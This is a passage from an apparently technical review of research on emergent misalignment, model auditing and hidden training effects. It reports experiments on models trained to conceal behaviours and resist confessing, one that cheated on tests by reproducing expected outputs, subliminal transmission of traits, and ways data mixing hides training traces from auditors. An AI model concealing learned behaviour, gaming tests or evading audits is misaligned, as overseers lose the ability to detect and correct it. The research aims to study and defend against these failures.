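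The training method may matter too. Many of these studies use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposed that a tight limit pushes a model towards one broad change of personality because it lacks the capacity to learn a specific skill. Cundy tried ranks from 2 to 512, and misalignment peaked at about 50. The peak suggests the limit has some influence, but if limited capacity were the whole explanation, the smallest add-ons should have produced the most misalignment.

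### How reliably the effect appears

In the largest replication, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code, with two training runs for each. They then had the models complete 240 neutral openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. The effect did replicate in GPT-4o, and it grew with model size (correlation 0.67).

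The misalignment also appeared late in training. The researchers tested versions of each model saved along the way, and on average the last version without significant misalignment already had 93% of the coding skill. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, they could have avoided this by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is a product of overtraining that developers can avoid.

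That conclusion is too strong for data other than code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average with less than 40% of the task learned. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. Some of this may be ordinary learning, because their test includes questions about human safety. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misaligned replies to between 17% and 35% of broad questions from four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. The apparent need for a very large model seems specific to insecure code, which is a weak trigger for misalignment.

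The late onset of misalignment is in tension with the argument that the general lesson is easier, since one might then expect misalignment to arrive with the skill or before it. This may be partly because "onset" here means the first statistically significant difference, so a small early change would go unnoticed. Nadaf found one such change in Qwen2.5 14B. In 69% of groups of test prompts, the first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually kept growing as training loss fell, which also suggests a gradual process.

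Results from the same 14-billion-parameter model cast some doubt on the teaching control. After 375 steps, Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which reverses the original result. Such low rates from one small model don't overturn the finding in GPT-4o, but the evidence that implied intention makes the difference comes mainly from larger models.

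A single misalignment rate can also hide what a model has learned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good replies, and those models showed almost no change.

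Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad answers differed greatly in the kinds of bad answers they gave. Two models might each give bad answers to one question in ten, with one flattering its users and the other deceiving them. Someone who knew only that a model was "misaligned at 10%", or that some misalignment direction had become active, could not tell which to expect. The study had only one training run for each combination, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance, and it measured behaviour without looking inside the models. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that narrow bad data always teach the same broad value.

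### Whether narrow good data spread in the same way

Safety data are meant to teach good behaviour, so a developer needs to know whether the effects of a few narrow good examples would spread as widely as those of bad ones. This is hard to test on a typical chat model, which gives misaligned answers to almost no ordinary questions before the training and so has little room to improve. Narrow good data did no broad harm in OpenAI's good-advice models or in the matched controls of Domingues and colleagues, but these tests could hardly have shown a broad benefit.

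The reversal experiment is the clearest direct test, because it began with a model that had room to improve. A small amount of correct health advice removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, even though the advice contained nothing about enslaving humanity. Narrow good data can therefore improve behavior outside its own subject. But GPT-4o had behaved well until it was trained on the insecure code, and restoring a disposition that a model recently had may be much easier than teaching it a new one.

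In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether one good trait brings another. They suspected that models comply with some harmful requests out of eagerness to please, so reducing sycophancy might increase refusals. They fine-tuned three Qwen models on flattering replies while adding a sycophancy feature to the activations, so that training would instill less of the trait in the weights, and then removed the feature. The largest model ended up 62% less sycophantic than one trained on the same replies in the ordinary way. It refused only 2.1% more harmful requests, in relative terms, and the smallest model refused fewer than before. Using a random feature instead sometimes worked just as well.

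The benefit was clearer when users pressed for an answer. Ordinary training on flattery had weakened refusal under pressure, and the method reversed about 95% of that loss in the largest model. Reducing sycophancy apparently helps refusal when pleasing the user is the problem, but does little otherwise. The experiment is only indirect evidence about narrow safety data because it limited a bad trait rather than training a good one.

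Even examples with good content can do some harm. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and on the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Both made the models broadly misaligned, the downvoted answers more so. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment, along with some incoherence, after a few training steps on harmless human-written text. Human replies differ from a chat model's in tone and style, and moving a model away from its usual replies may weaken its usual conduct.

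The training loss may explain the difference between good and bad data. A good reply that the model would have given anyway already has a high probability, so it adds little to the loss and barely changes the weights. Bad advice is improbable, so it changes them much more. If so, the model generalizes from the surprising part of the data, whether good or bad. A safety-trained model would learn almost nothing from another thousand polite refusals of obvious crimes. It would learn more from replies to the difficult dilemmas used at Anthropic, since the model's unaided replies were often worse than the rewritten ones. No study in this group tested that prediction by holding the subject fixed and varying how surprising the good examples were.

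### What pretraining supplies and what the data select

The general lesson can be easy to learn only if the model already has something general to strengthen. Nadaf looked for it before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5 14B on identical replies, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the replies were the same, the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker. He summarised these differences with four directions for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random sets.

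He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions reduced them only to 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The model also failed to learn the narrow task while the directions were missing. Its rate of bad advice in the training subject fell from 90% to zero, as one would expect if it learned to give bad medical advice by taking on a reckless character. Nadaf cautions that he scored the narrow task and the broad misbehaviour on the same alignment scale, so the two drops are not independent evidence. The model had also already had chat training, which could have given it its sense of a reckless speaker.

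Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such features back to pretraining text. They found 25 features across their four models that produced misalignment when strengthened, and for most of these they ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated the feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data are not public, so these pages show only what kind of text could have formed the features.

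Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably reproduce the effect. Lightly cleaned versions, presented as replies to invented prompts, gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and many of the models' other replies were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent replies. Questions and answers inspired by random pages gave 4.0% in the same model. So both the content and its presentation as an assistant's answer mattered. One interpretation in the paper is that pretraining forms the character and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant. The answers need not come from a model, since human forum posts also had an effect in the chemistry experiment.

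Pretraining only partly determines the outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared scores question by question and found a correlation of only about 0.3 between a pretrained model and the misaligned models trained from it. Activations from before the harmful training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. The rest depended on other factors, including which dataset the model had trained on.

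Nadaf tested how much breadth adds to this effect by keeping the total amount of bad data fixed and drawing it from either one subject or four. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the single-subject models averaged 15.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and a two-subject mixture of code and financial advice reached 41.0%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of prepared answers, showed a small but reliable increase in misalignment when the data covered more subjects. A model trained on an equally varied mixture of harmless data gave misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time.

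In these experiments, the fault the examples shared mattered far more than the number of subjects they covered. The model already had a broad disposition from pretraining that explained the fault, and examples from one subject were enough for training to select it. Narrow data might spread a safety value in the same way, but only if the model already has a suitable disposition and the examples favour it over simpler explanations, such as a habit of giving a stock apology.

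## How mixing in other data affects the traces of training

Training on a narrow dataset can leave traces that an auditor can read even when the model is processing unrelated input. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used such traces to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. When they mixed ordinary web text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared. Their method is a form of model diffing, and by that test broader data make training less legible, the opposite of what the argument for diverse data predicts.

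### Reading the difference on unrelated text

The method needs the model before and after fine-tuning, but not the training data. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each position and averaged the difference over all the texts.

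Suppose the average activation at the third token is (2, 1) before training on articles about baking and (2, 5) afterwards, a difference of (0, 4). If the second number is higher when a text is about baking, the trained model now represents baking even at the start of a text about tax law.

To translate the difference into words, the researchers gave the trained model a prompt with a repeating pattern, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference. The model then tended to continue the pattern with words for whatever the new activation represented. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". Across the kinds of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training.

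They also steered the trained model with the difference while it answered 20 ordinary prompts. One model, trained to be fond of cats, offered a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

An AI auditor, GPT-5, received the words and the steered answers and guessed what the training was about. A second model graded each guess from 1 to 5. For models trained on false facts, a guess that named only the topic got a 2, and a higher grade required naming specific false claims, such as that you should bake cakes at 450 degrees. For comparison, other auditors could only prompt the two versions of the model and read the replies.

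| Auditor | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Twenty of the 33 models were trained on articles containing false facts. Six were trained on bad advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment, six on a word-guessing game, and one on number sequences that made it prefer cats. None were trained on safety data, so applying the result to safety fine-tuning requires extrapolating.

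For some of the models, the researchers subtracted the activations of the pretrained model instead of the chat model. This was a harder test, because the difference also included everything the model had learned in chat training, but the auditor did about equally well.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so when the topic is different.

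They tested this by undoing the change along one direction only. Let *d* be the average difference rescaled to length 1. At each token, they replaced the trained model's activation with

*h*′ = *h*(trained) − *d*⟨*d*, *h*(trained) − *h*(original)⟩.

In the baking example, *d* is (0, 1). If a token's activation is (3, 2) in the original model and (4, 7) in the trained one, the new activation is (4, 2). Its first number comes from the trained model and its second from the original.

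If the overfitting account is right, this should increase the loss on the training articles, where a constant representation of baking is useful, and reduce the loss on ordinary text, where that representation interferes. Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In a Gemma model, the loss rose on the training articles but also rose slightly on ordinary text. Replacing activations along other directions was also unusually disruptive in that model, so its result on ordinary text was inconclusive. In all three models, control directions computed from the differences between activations at randomly chosen pairs of tokens had much smaller effects on the training articles than the real direction did.

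### Adding unrelated text

Minder and colleagues trained three small models on 40,000 articles about each of three false facts and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. They kept the number of articles fixed, so training on fewer articles could not explain a weaker trace.

Adding one web text for every ten articles substantially weakened the traces. With equal numbers of web texts and articles, the auditors' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With two web texts per article, steered text was hardly more similar to the training articles than unsteered text, although a few relevant words could still appear in the Qwen model.

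Mixing in web text weakened the trace, but it also weakened the models' belief in the false facts they were trained on. The researchers measured this belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a comparison between a true and a false account. In the Llama model, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace but also lowered the belief score. The other two models showed a much milder version of this trade-off. Training on fewer articles, with no web text, also weakened both the trace and the belief, so a fainter trace can mean that the model learned less.

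The large effect of so little web text is surprising. Suppose the word "cake" makes up 5% of the tokens in the baking articles and 0.1% in web texts of the same length. A model that had to give "cake" the same probability everywhere would minimise its loss by using the word's average rate in the training data. That average is 5% with the articles alone, 4.55% with one web text per ten articles, and 2.55% with equal numbers. By this reasoning, the smallest amount of web text should barely matter.

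But a real model can use the surrounding words to tell the two kinds of text apart, giving "cake" 5% in one and 0.1% in the other. Training rewards this distinction only when some web texts are mixed in with the articles. A few are enough, much as a few levels with a moved coin were in CoinRun. If this explanation is correct, mixing partly confines what the model learns from the articles to texts where it is relevant. An auditor who looks only at unrelated text will then miss it, even if the model has learned it well.

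Ordinary chat training is the clearest case of a large change without a readable trace. The researchers found minimal traces or none when they applied the method to chat fine-tuning, and partial traces when they applied it to image-and-text models fine-tuned for a particular domain. Chat training changes how a model responds to almost every request, but the method detects little or none of this change because the training examples have no common subject.

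### A hidden lesson or a weaker one

Other methods can still detect some of what mixing hides. Kocher and colleagues, whose method lists the tokens that training made more likely, repeated the mixing test on a Qwen model trained on false baking facts. At every ratio, up to two web texts per article, their lists contained more relevant words than the activation differences did, and the auditor got better grades using them. However, they tested only one family of models and compared their method with a version of the activation-difference method that converts differences directly into token scores. Minder and colleagues had found that version weaker than the repeating prompt.

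What can be found in a model also depends on the text examined. Kocher and colleagues studied a Llama model with 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score from reward models, the systems that rate replies during training. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. On ordinary web text, the list of boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing it. On multilingual text, the list filled with words for colours, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish. This fits the idea that how easily a lesson can be read depends on the context.

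Unrelated data can leave its own traces. As the share of web text rose, pornographic words often became more likely. One explanation in the paper is that earlier instruction training had suppressed these words and further training on web text brought them back. A developer who dilutes a safety dataset with raw web text might therefore undo some of the model's existing restraint.

Mixing in other data can leave an auditor with less to find. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. One test used six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, with ordinary chats making up half of the data. Auditors using the oracle averaged about 2 out of 5, as did auditors using the older activation-difference method. A 2 meant identifying the subject of the advice,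 and a higher grade required noticing that something was wrong with the model. But the chats had largely prevented emergent misalignment, which appeared in only one of the six models. The grades may therefore have been low because the models had learned little beyond the bad advice itself.

The oracles could also extract some secrets from models whose fine-tuning data were 90% ordinary chat. Some of these models gave clues to a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read the model's internals. Other models' answers reflected an assumption about the user's gender that the models denied making. An oracle trained on only one kind of question identified the gender 91% of the time with the best training settings, but only 65% with the next best. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

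In these tests, the researchers asked directly about the secret. For the models trained on bad advice, the oracle was only asked, in open-ended terms, to describe the text. After heavy mixing, an auditor who already suspects something specific may be able to confirm it, but one who doesn't know what to look for learns only the topic.

Adding a third type of task to the oracle's own training data, with the total fixed at 400,000 examples, improved most of the oracle's scores. As with the probes fitted on broader data, this improved the tool used to read the model without changing the model being examined.

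*Pando* (2026) found that mixing in general text had little effect on how well agents could audit a model. The models were trained to make car-purchase decisions without explaining them, and some had one example of general text added for every four training examples. Agents with a tool that uses gradients to estimate what the model's decisions depend on averaged 82.2% on held-out cases without mixing and 85.9% with either web text or general instructions. With a related tool, the average fell from 87.6% without mixing to 87.0% with web text and 86.3% with general instructions. These agents had to work out how the model decides, and a constant trace of the topic would not have helped much with that.

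### The topic of the data and the value it teaches

A supporter of diverse data can reply that the trace that disappears with mixing was never one of the model's values and may identify only the subject of the data. A grade of 2 in the mixing experiment required only identifying that subject. On this view, mixing makes the subject harder to detect, but it remains unclear whether the model's values become easier or harder to read.

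Sheshadri and colleagues found a case that supports the reply. One of their AuditBench models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely reproduced the expected test results. Features inside the model pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the auditing agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to discover the cheating.

The model that liked cats is evidence against the strongest version of the reply. Its training data consisted of number sequences that never mentioned animals, yet the activation differences produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", and the auditor identified the preference without asking the model anything. The trace therefore revealed a disposition unrelated to the visible topic of the data. However, this is only one model, and a fondness for cats is much simpler than a safety value.

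A trace of the training data can also lead an auditor to the disposition. Another AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When a tool made it write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. This was a clue about the training data, so the auditor still had to confirm the disposition by comparing how the model treated people from different companies. The auditor found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

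The reply is therefore partly right. The mixing experiment is good evidence that adding unrelated data makes a narrow dataset harder to identify, but weak evidence about whether it makes a value harder to read. Whether or not it does, a developer who relies on model diffing to catch what a model learned unintentionally loses useful clues by mixing.

### Documents and demonstrations

AuditBench's document-trained models were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they also confessed more readily at first, admitting their hidden behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for the models trained on demonstrations. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by using a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The stronger method reduced the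 rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, but only 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stronger. These models differ in both the form of the data and the strength of the secrecy training, so the comparison overstates the effect of form.

When models had the weaker secrecy training, auditors limited to conversation succeeded on 40.2% of attempts with document-trained models and about 34% with the others. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate with document-trained models to 46.9% on average and barely changed it with the others. When models had the stronger secrecy training, the same tools reduced success by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points, partly because noisy results can send an auditor after false leads.

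Even the smaller gap may have little to do with whether the training data were documents or demonstrations. The researchers used far fewer demonstrations than documents. They also mixed the demonstrations of each behaviour with an equal number of ordinary conversations, but describe no such addition to the documents. In the mixing experiment, adding an equal amount of unrelated data to the narrow data was enough to make the auditors fail, so the ordinary conversations could account for some of the difference. Every model's secrecy training also included demonstrations of the behaviour, which further blurs the comparison. Isolating the effect of form would require documents and demonstrations of equal length, with the same share of ordinary text in each.

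## Inspecting the dataset before training

Before training on a dataset, a developer can try to predict how it will change the model. This matters more as data get broader, because nobody can read 200,000 varied examples closely enough to notice every unintended pattern, whereas one person can read a thousand similar refusals. An accurate prediction would also let an outsider anticipate the model's behaviour without finding a clean direction in its activations after training.

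### Splitting the reward into concepts

Bhalla and colleagues, whose formula describes how training reweights a model's replies by their rewards, split the reward into a sum of scores, one for each concept that makes people prefer a reply:

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp[(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …) / β]

Suppose a model gives two replies to a question equally often, one accurate and plain, the other inaccurate but full of bold text and emoji. The preference data reward accuracy with 1 point and, by accident, formatting with 1.5 points. If β = 1, training weights the accurate reply by a factor of e¹ = 2.7 and the inaccurate one by e¹·⁵ = 4.5, so the inaccurate reply rises from 50% to 62%. If the developer subtracts the formatting score from the reward, the factors become 2.7 and 1, and the accurate reply rises to 73% instead. Subtracting the score twice would cut the inaccurate reply to 8%, because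 the model would learn to avoid formatting.

This only works neatly if the concepts are independent. If accurate replies also tend to have more formatting, penalising one will affect the other.

### An audit of preference data

To find the concepts, Bhalla and colleagues used Dolci, the open training data behind Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its demonstrations and ran a sparse autoencoder over the prompts and replies in its preference pairs. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. For each kind of prompt and each concept in the replies, they calculated

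Δ = (average of chosen minus rejected on these prompts) − (the same average on all other prompts).

For example, if a refusal concept is 0.3 stronger in the chosen replies to requests for everyday advice, but only 0.1 stronger elsewhere, Δ is 0.2. That would warn that training may make the model refuse harmless requests. A count of refusals across the whole dataset would not reveal this, because it would be the same if people had preferred refusals only for dangerous requests.

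The researchers also grouped pairs by the concepts that appeared in either reply, then looked for groups in which people had favoured or rejected a concept unusually often. They tested the differences statistically and, in this dataset-wide version, kept only those that had the same sign in both halves of the data. A viewing tool shows the strongest results, with sample prompts and a summary written by a language model.

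To check the predictions, they trained the model on the preference pairs and measured how much each concept changed in its replies. The dataset-wide predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes (*R*² = 0.9), and the predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The second figure is lower partly because a single kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from replies to Dolci's own prompts, so they may overstate how well the audit predicts behaviour in new situations.

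The audit found many pairs in which the chosen reply helped with an unsafe request. As expected, models refused fewer harmful requests after preference training. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sounded alarming, so the training seems to have made them less likely to refuse any request without improving their judgement of harm. Other pairs rewarded agreeing with users' speculative physics, writing questionable fan fiction, adding links on sensitive topics, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. All four behaviours became more common after training.

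*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests that a similar check could work for reinforcement learning. Five traits that had almost no correlation with the reward at the start varied about one-ninth as much during training as ten other traits.

### How well the corrections worked

Bhalla and colleagues tried four corrections: filtering the data, subtracting a concept's score from the reward, inoculation prompting, and steering activations during training. When they targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too. Corrections based on sparse-autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the formatting.

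Of the corrections compared on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only changing the reward fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can stop a model from learning to comply, but a larger change to the reward can teach it to refuse, as in the example where the formatting score is subtracted twice. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

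Steering during training had a side effect that matters for legibility. To strengthen refusal, the researchers steered the model away from refusing while it trained on the chosen replies, so that its weights would compensate. Afterwards, steering along the refusal direction had less effect, even when they recomputed the direction. The model had apparently learned to bypass the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected replies worked better and left the direction more usable.

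The four behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to correct. The best correction reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links, which were almost always invented. The model still sometimes wrote the fan fiction even after the researchers had filtered matching examples out of the preference data. They found many more such examples in the demonstrations from the previous stage, so a developer needs to audit every stage of training.

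### Persona vectors

A developer who already has a trait in mind can use a more direct test. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy. They computed each one by subtracting a model's average activation under instructions to suppress the trait from its average under instructions to show it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give their formula for scoring a training example:

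score = ⟨*v*, *a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)⟩

Here *v* is the persona vector, *a*(*x*, *y*) is the activation for prompt *x* with the reply in the dataset, and *a*(*x*, *y*′) is the activation with the model's own reply before training. Suppose *v* is (0, 1) and the activation for a flattering training reply is (3, 5). If the activation for the model's own reply is (3, 2), the score is 3, so training should make the model more sycophantic. If it is also (3, 5), the score is 0, because the training reply is no more flattering than the model's own.

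Kowal and colleagues tested such scores by filtering data and retraining. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the trained models less "evil", as rated by another model. Training on only the top 10–20% could make them more evil than training on the full dataset. The scores were less reliable when the training data only distantly resembled the behaviour of interest, for example when mistakes in mathematics problems might make a model evil. A slower method that uses gradients did better in those cases.

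The filter also worked on real conversations. Its simplest version scores only the reply in the dataset. A model trained on the safest 5% of the conversations followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. Both scores are very low, though, because the judge's scale runs to 100.

Nadaf used a different calculation to predict the effect of insecure code. Before fine-tuning, he estimated how much the first training step would favour misaligned answers to various test prompts. The estimates correlated at 0.785 to 0.800 with the changes he measured after 20 to 375 steps. The correlation was only slightly lower for the harmless teaching version of the data, so the estimates indicate which prompts training will affect but do not distinguish harmful data from harmless data.

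Predictions before fine-tuning may be possible because many of these directions come from pretraining, as the persona features behind emergent misalignment seem to. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from the base version of Olmo 3 also changed the behaviour of a fine-tuned version. For one trait, though, vectors extracted before about 3 trillion tokens of pretraining had no clear effect.

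*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method for extracting persona vectors fails for some traits, although a related fine-tuned model may supply the missing vector. A low score for one trait is also not evidence of its opposite. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared how training on 24 traits shifted a model's activations. After the researchers removed the shift common to all the traits, pairs with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs.

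A developer can also miss a change by checking for the wrong trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained models on data that made them hallucinate, or make things up. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way complied with 72% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 20% when it was trained on sycophantic data instead. A developer who scored the data only for hallucination would not have expected the higher compliance.

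The researchers then repeated the training while adding the hallucination vector to the activations, so that training would shift the weights less toward hallucination. At the highest strength, compliance with harmful requests fell to 4%, but the model's hallucination score was still 77%. The correction changed refusal much more than hallucination, the trait it targeted. Each result comes from a single run.

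### Subliminal learning

Some datasets have no visible pattern. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard replies in the wrong format and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often. Misaligned behaviour can pass between models in a similar way.

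The numbers look random, but the teacher's instruction slightly changes how likely each one is. Hu and colleagues show that the student's expected loss, if it had some instruction *s*, would be

*L*(*s*) = constant + *D*(teacher's predictions, student's predictions under *s*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When teacher and student are the same model, *D* is zero if *s* is the teacher's instruction and, under mild conditions, positive for any other.

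Suppose that loving cats makes the teacher choose 7 over 3 60% of the time instead of 50%. A student that picks up the same preference reduces its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 per number. Nobody would notice the difference in a single list, but over 100,000 numbers the total loss falls by about 2,000.

Researchers disagree about how easily this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when they used the same prompt in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when they left it out of testing.

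*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found subliminal learning when training all the weights of a small model, and also between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. The effect was strongest when the teacher and student were the same model. In that case, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase was 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14% of students did, and the median increase was 2.5 points. LoRA and a shared starting model therefore make the effect more likely, but neither is necessary.

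Removing suspicious examples may not help. When the same researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only the frequency of each number, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of small models and 5–36% in another.

Developers often have one model write the safety examples and then train a closely related model on them, which could pass on the first model's unintended traits. Varying the topics would not necessarily prevent this, since the same model would still have written every example.

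### Detecting patterns that people cannot see

Although people can't read a preference from the numbers, a model's response to the data can reveal it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a dataset, added the average to its activations on test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. Keyword searches and a language model that read the data had found nothing. The results for Qwen3 14B were mixed:

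| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried several strengths and reported the best result, which a developer could not do without already knowing the answer.

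Hu and colleagues instead search for an instruction that would make the data more probable. They optimise a string of numbers that takes the place of the instruction, ask the model to put it into words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction named the teacher's favourite animal. The method could find the animal even in datasets that did not change the student's preference. When they diluted the data with unrelated numbers, the method began to find the animal at about the same proportions at which the student began to prefer it.

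The method also worked on real preference data. The researchers used a hidden instruction to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and training on those pairs made models more sycophantic or misaligned. For almost all the models they tested, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction that revealed the trait. Attempts on randomly chosen pairs almost never did. The method was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from steering instead of an instruction.

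### Combining inspection with broader data

Inspecting a dataset can be quick. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds with the persona-vector formula and in 1,161 seconds with a standard gradient method. At those rates, 200,000 examples would take about 8 hours or 64 hours. Wang and Xu's team predicted the panda preference in 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. Broadening a dataset requires writing new examples, and the developer still has to train a model to find out whether they helped. Inspection can also take work, since the concept-level audit needs a sparse autoencoder for the model and a person to judge the results.

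But inspection can't supply information that the data lack. If harm and violent wording always occur together, an auditor can flag both but can't tell which one the model will learn to use. To separate them, the developer needs examples like the balloon question and has to know which cue to separate from harm.

An audit can therefore guide how the developer broadens the data. The developer can list the unintended concepts that accompany safe replies, add examples in which one appears without the other, and check the new examples for traits of the model that wrote them. This might also help with behaviours like sycophancy about physics, which Bhalla and colleagues struggled to correct partly because the preference data contained few other clear examples of sycophancy. They changed rewards and filtered data but did not test this kind of targeted broadening.

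A small training run can then show how far a trait is likely to spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of a trait in the training subject, *p*, predicts its rate in another subject, *q*, through

Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ *a* + *b* · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the two subjects. If *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions (one standard deviation above the middle) should do so for about 50% of questions about home repairs.

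Predictions for a model left out of the fit had a median *R*² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Both are bad traits, so it remains unknown whether the values taught by safety data spread as predictably.

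## Comparing a narrow and a broad dataset

A developer who has to choose between two datasets can train a model on each and test which one makes the value easier to read. But many things besides breadth affect a model's safety scores and its activations, so the comparison needs controls. One procedure is to:

1. Name the value and write down what a model that has it would do in specific cases.
2. List the substitutes a model could learn instead, such as a keyword, a topic or a stock phrase, and write test cases that separate each one from the value.
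3. Change one thing between the datasets.
4. Train on both for the same number of tokens and steps, several times each.
5. Compare the models' behaviour, then choose saved versions that behave alike.
6. Apply the chosen tests of legibility to those versions, on held-out cases.

### Changing one thing

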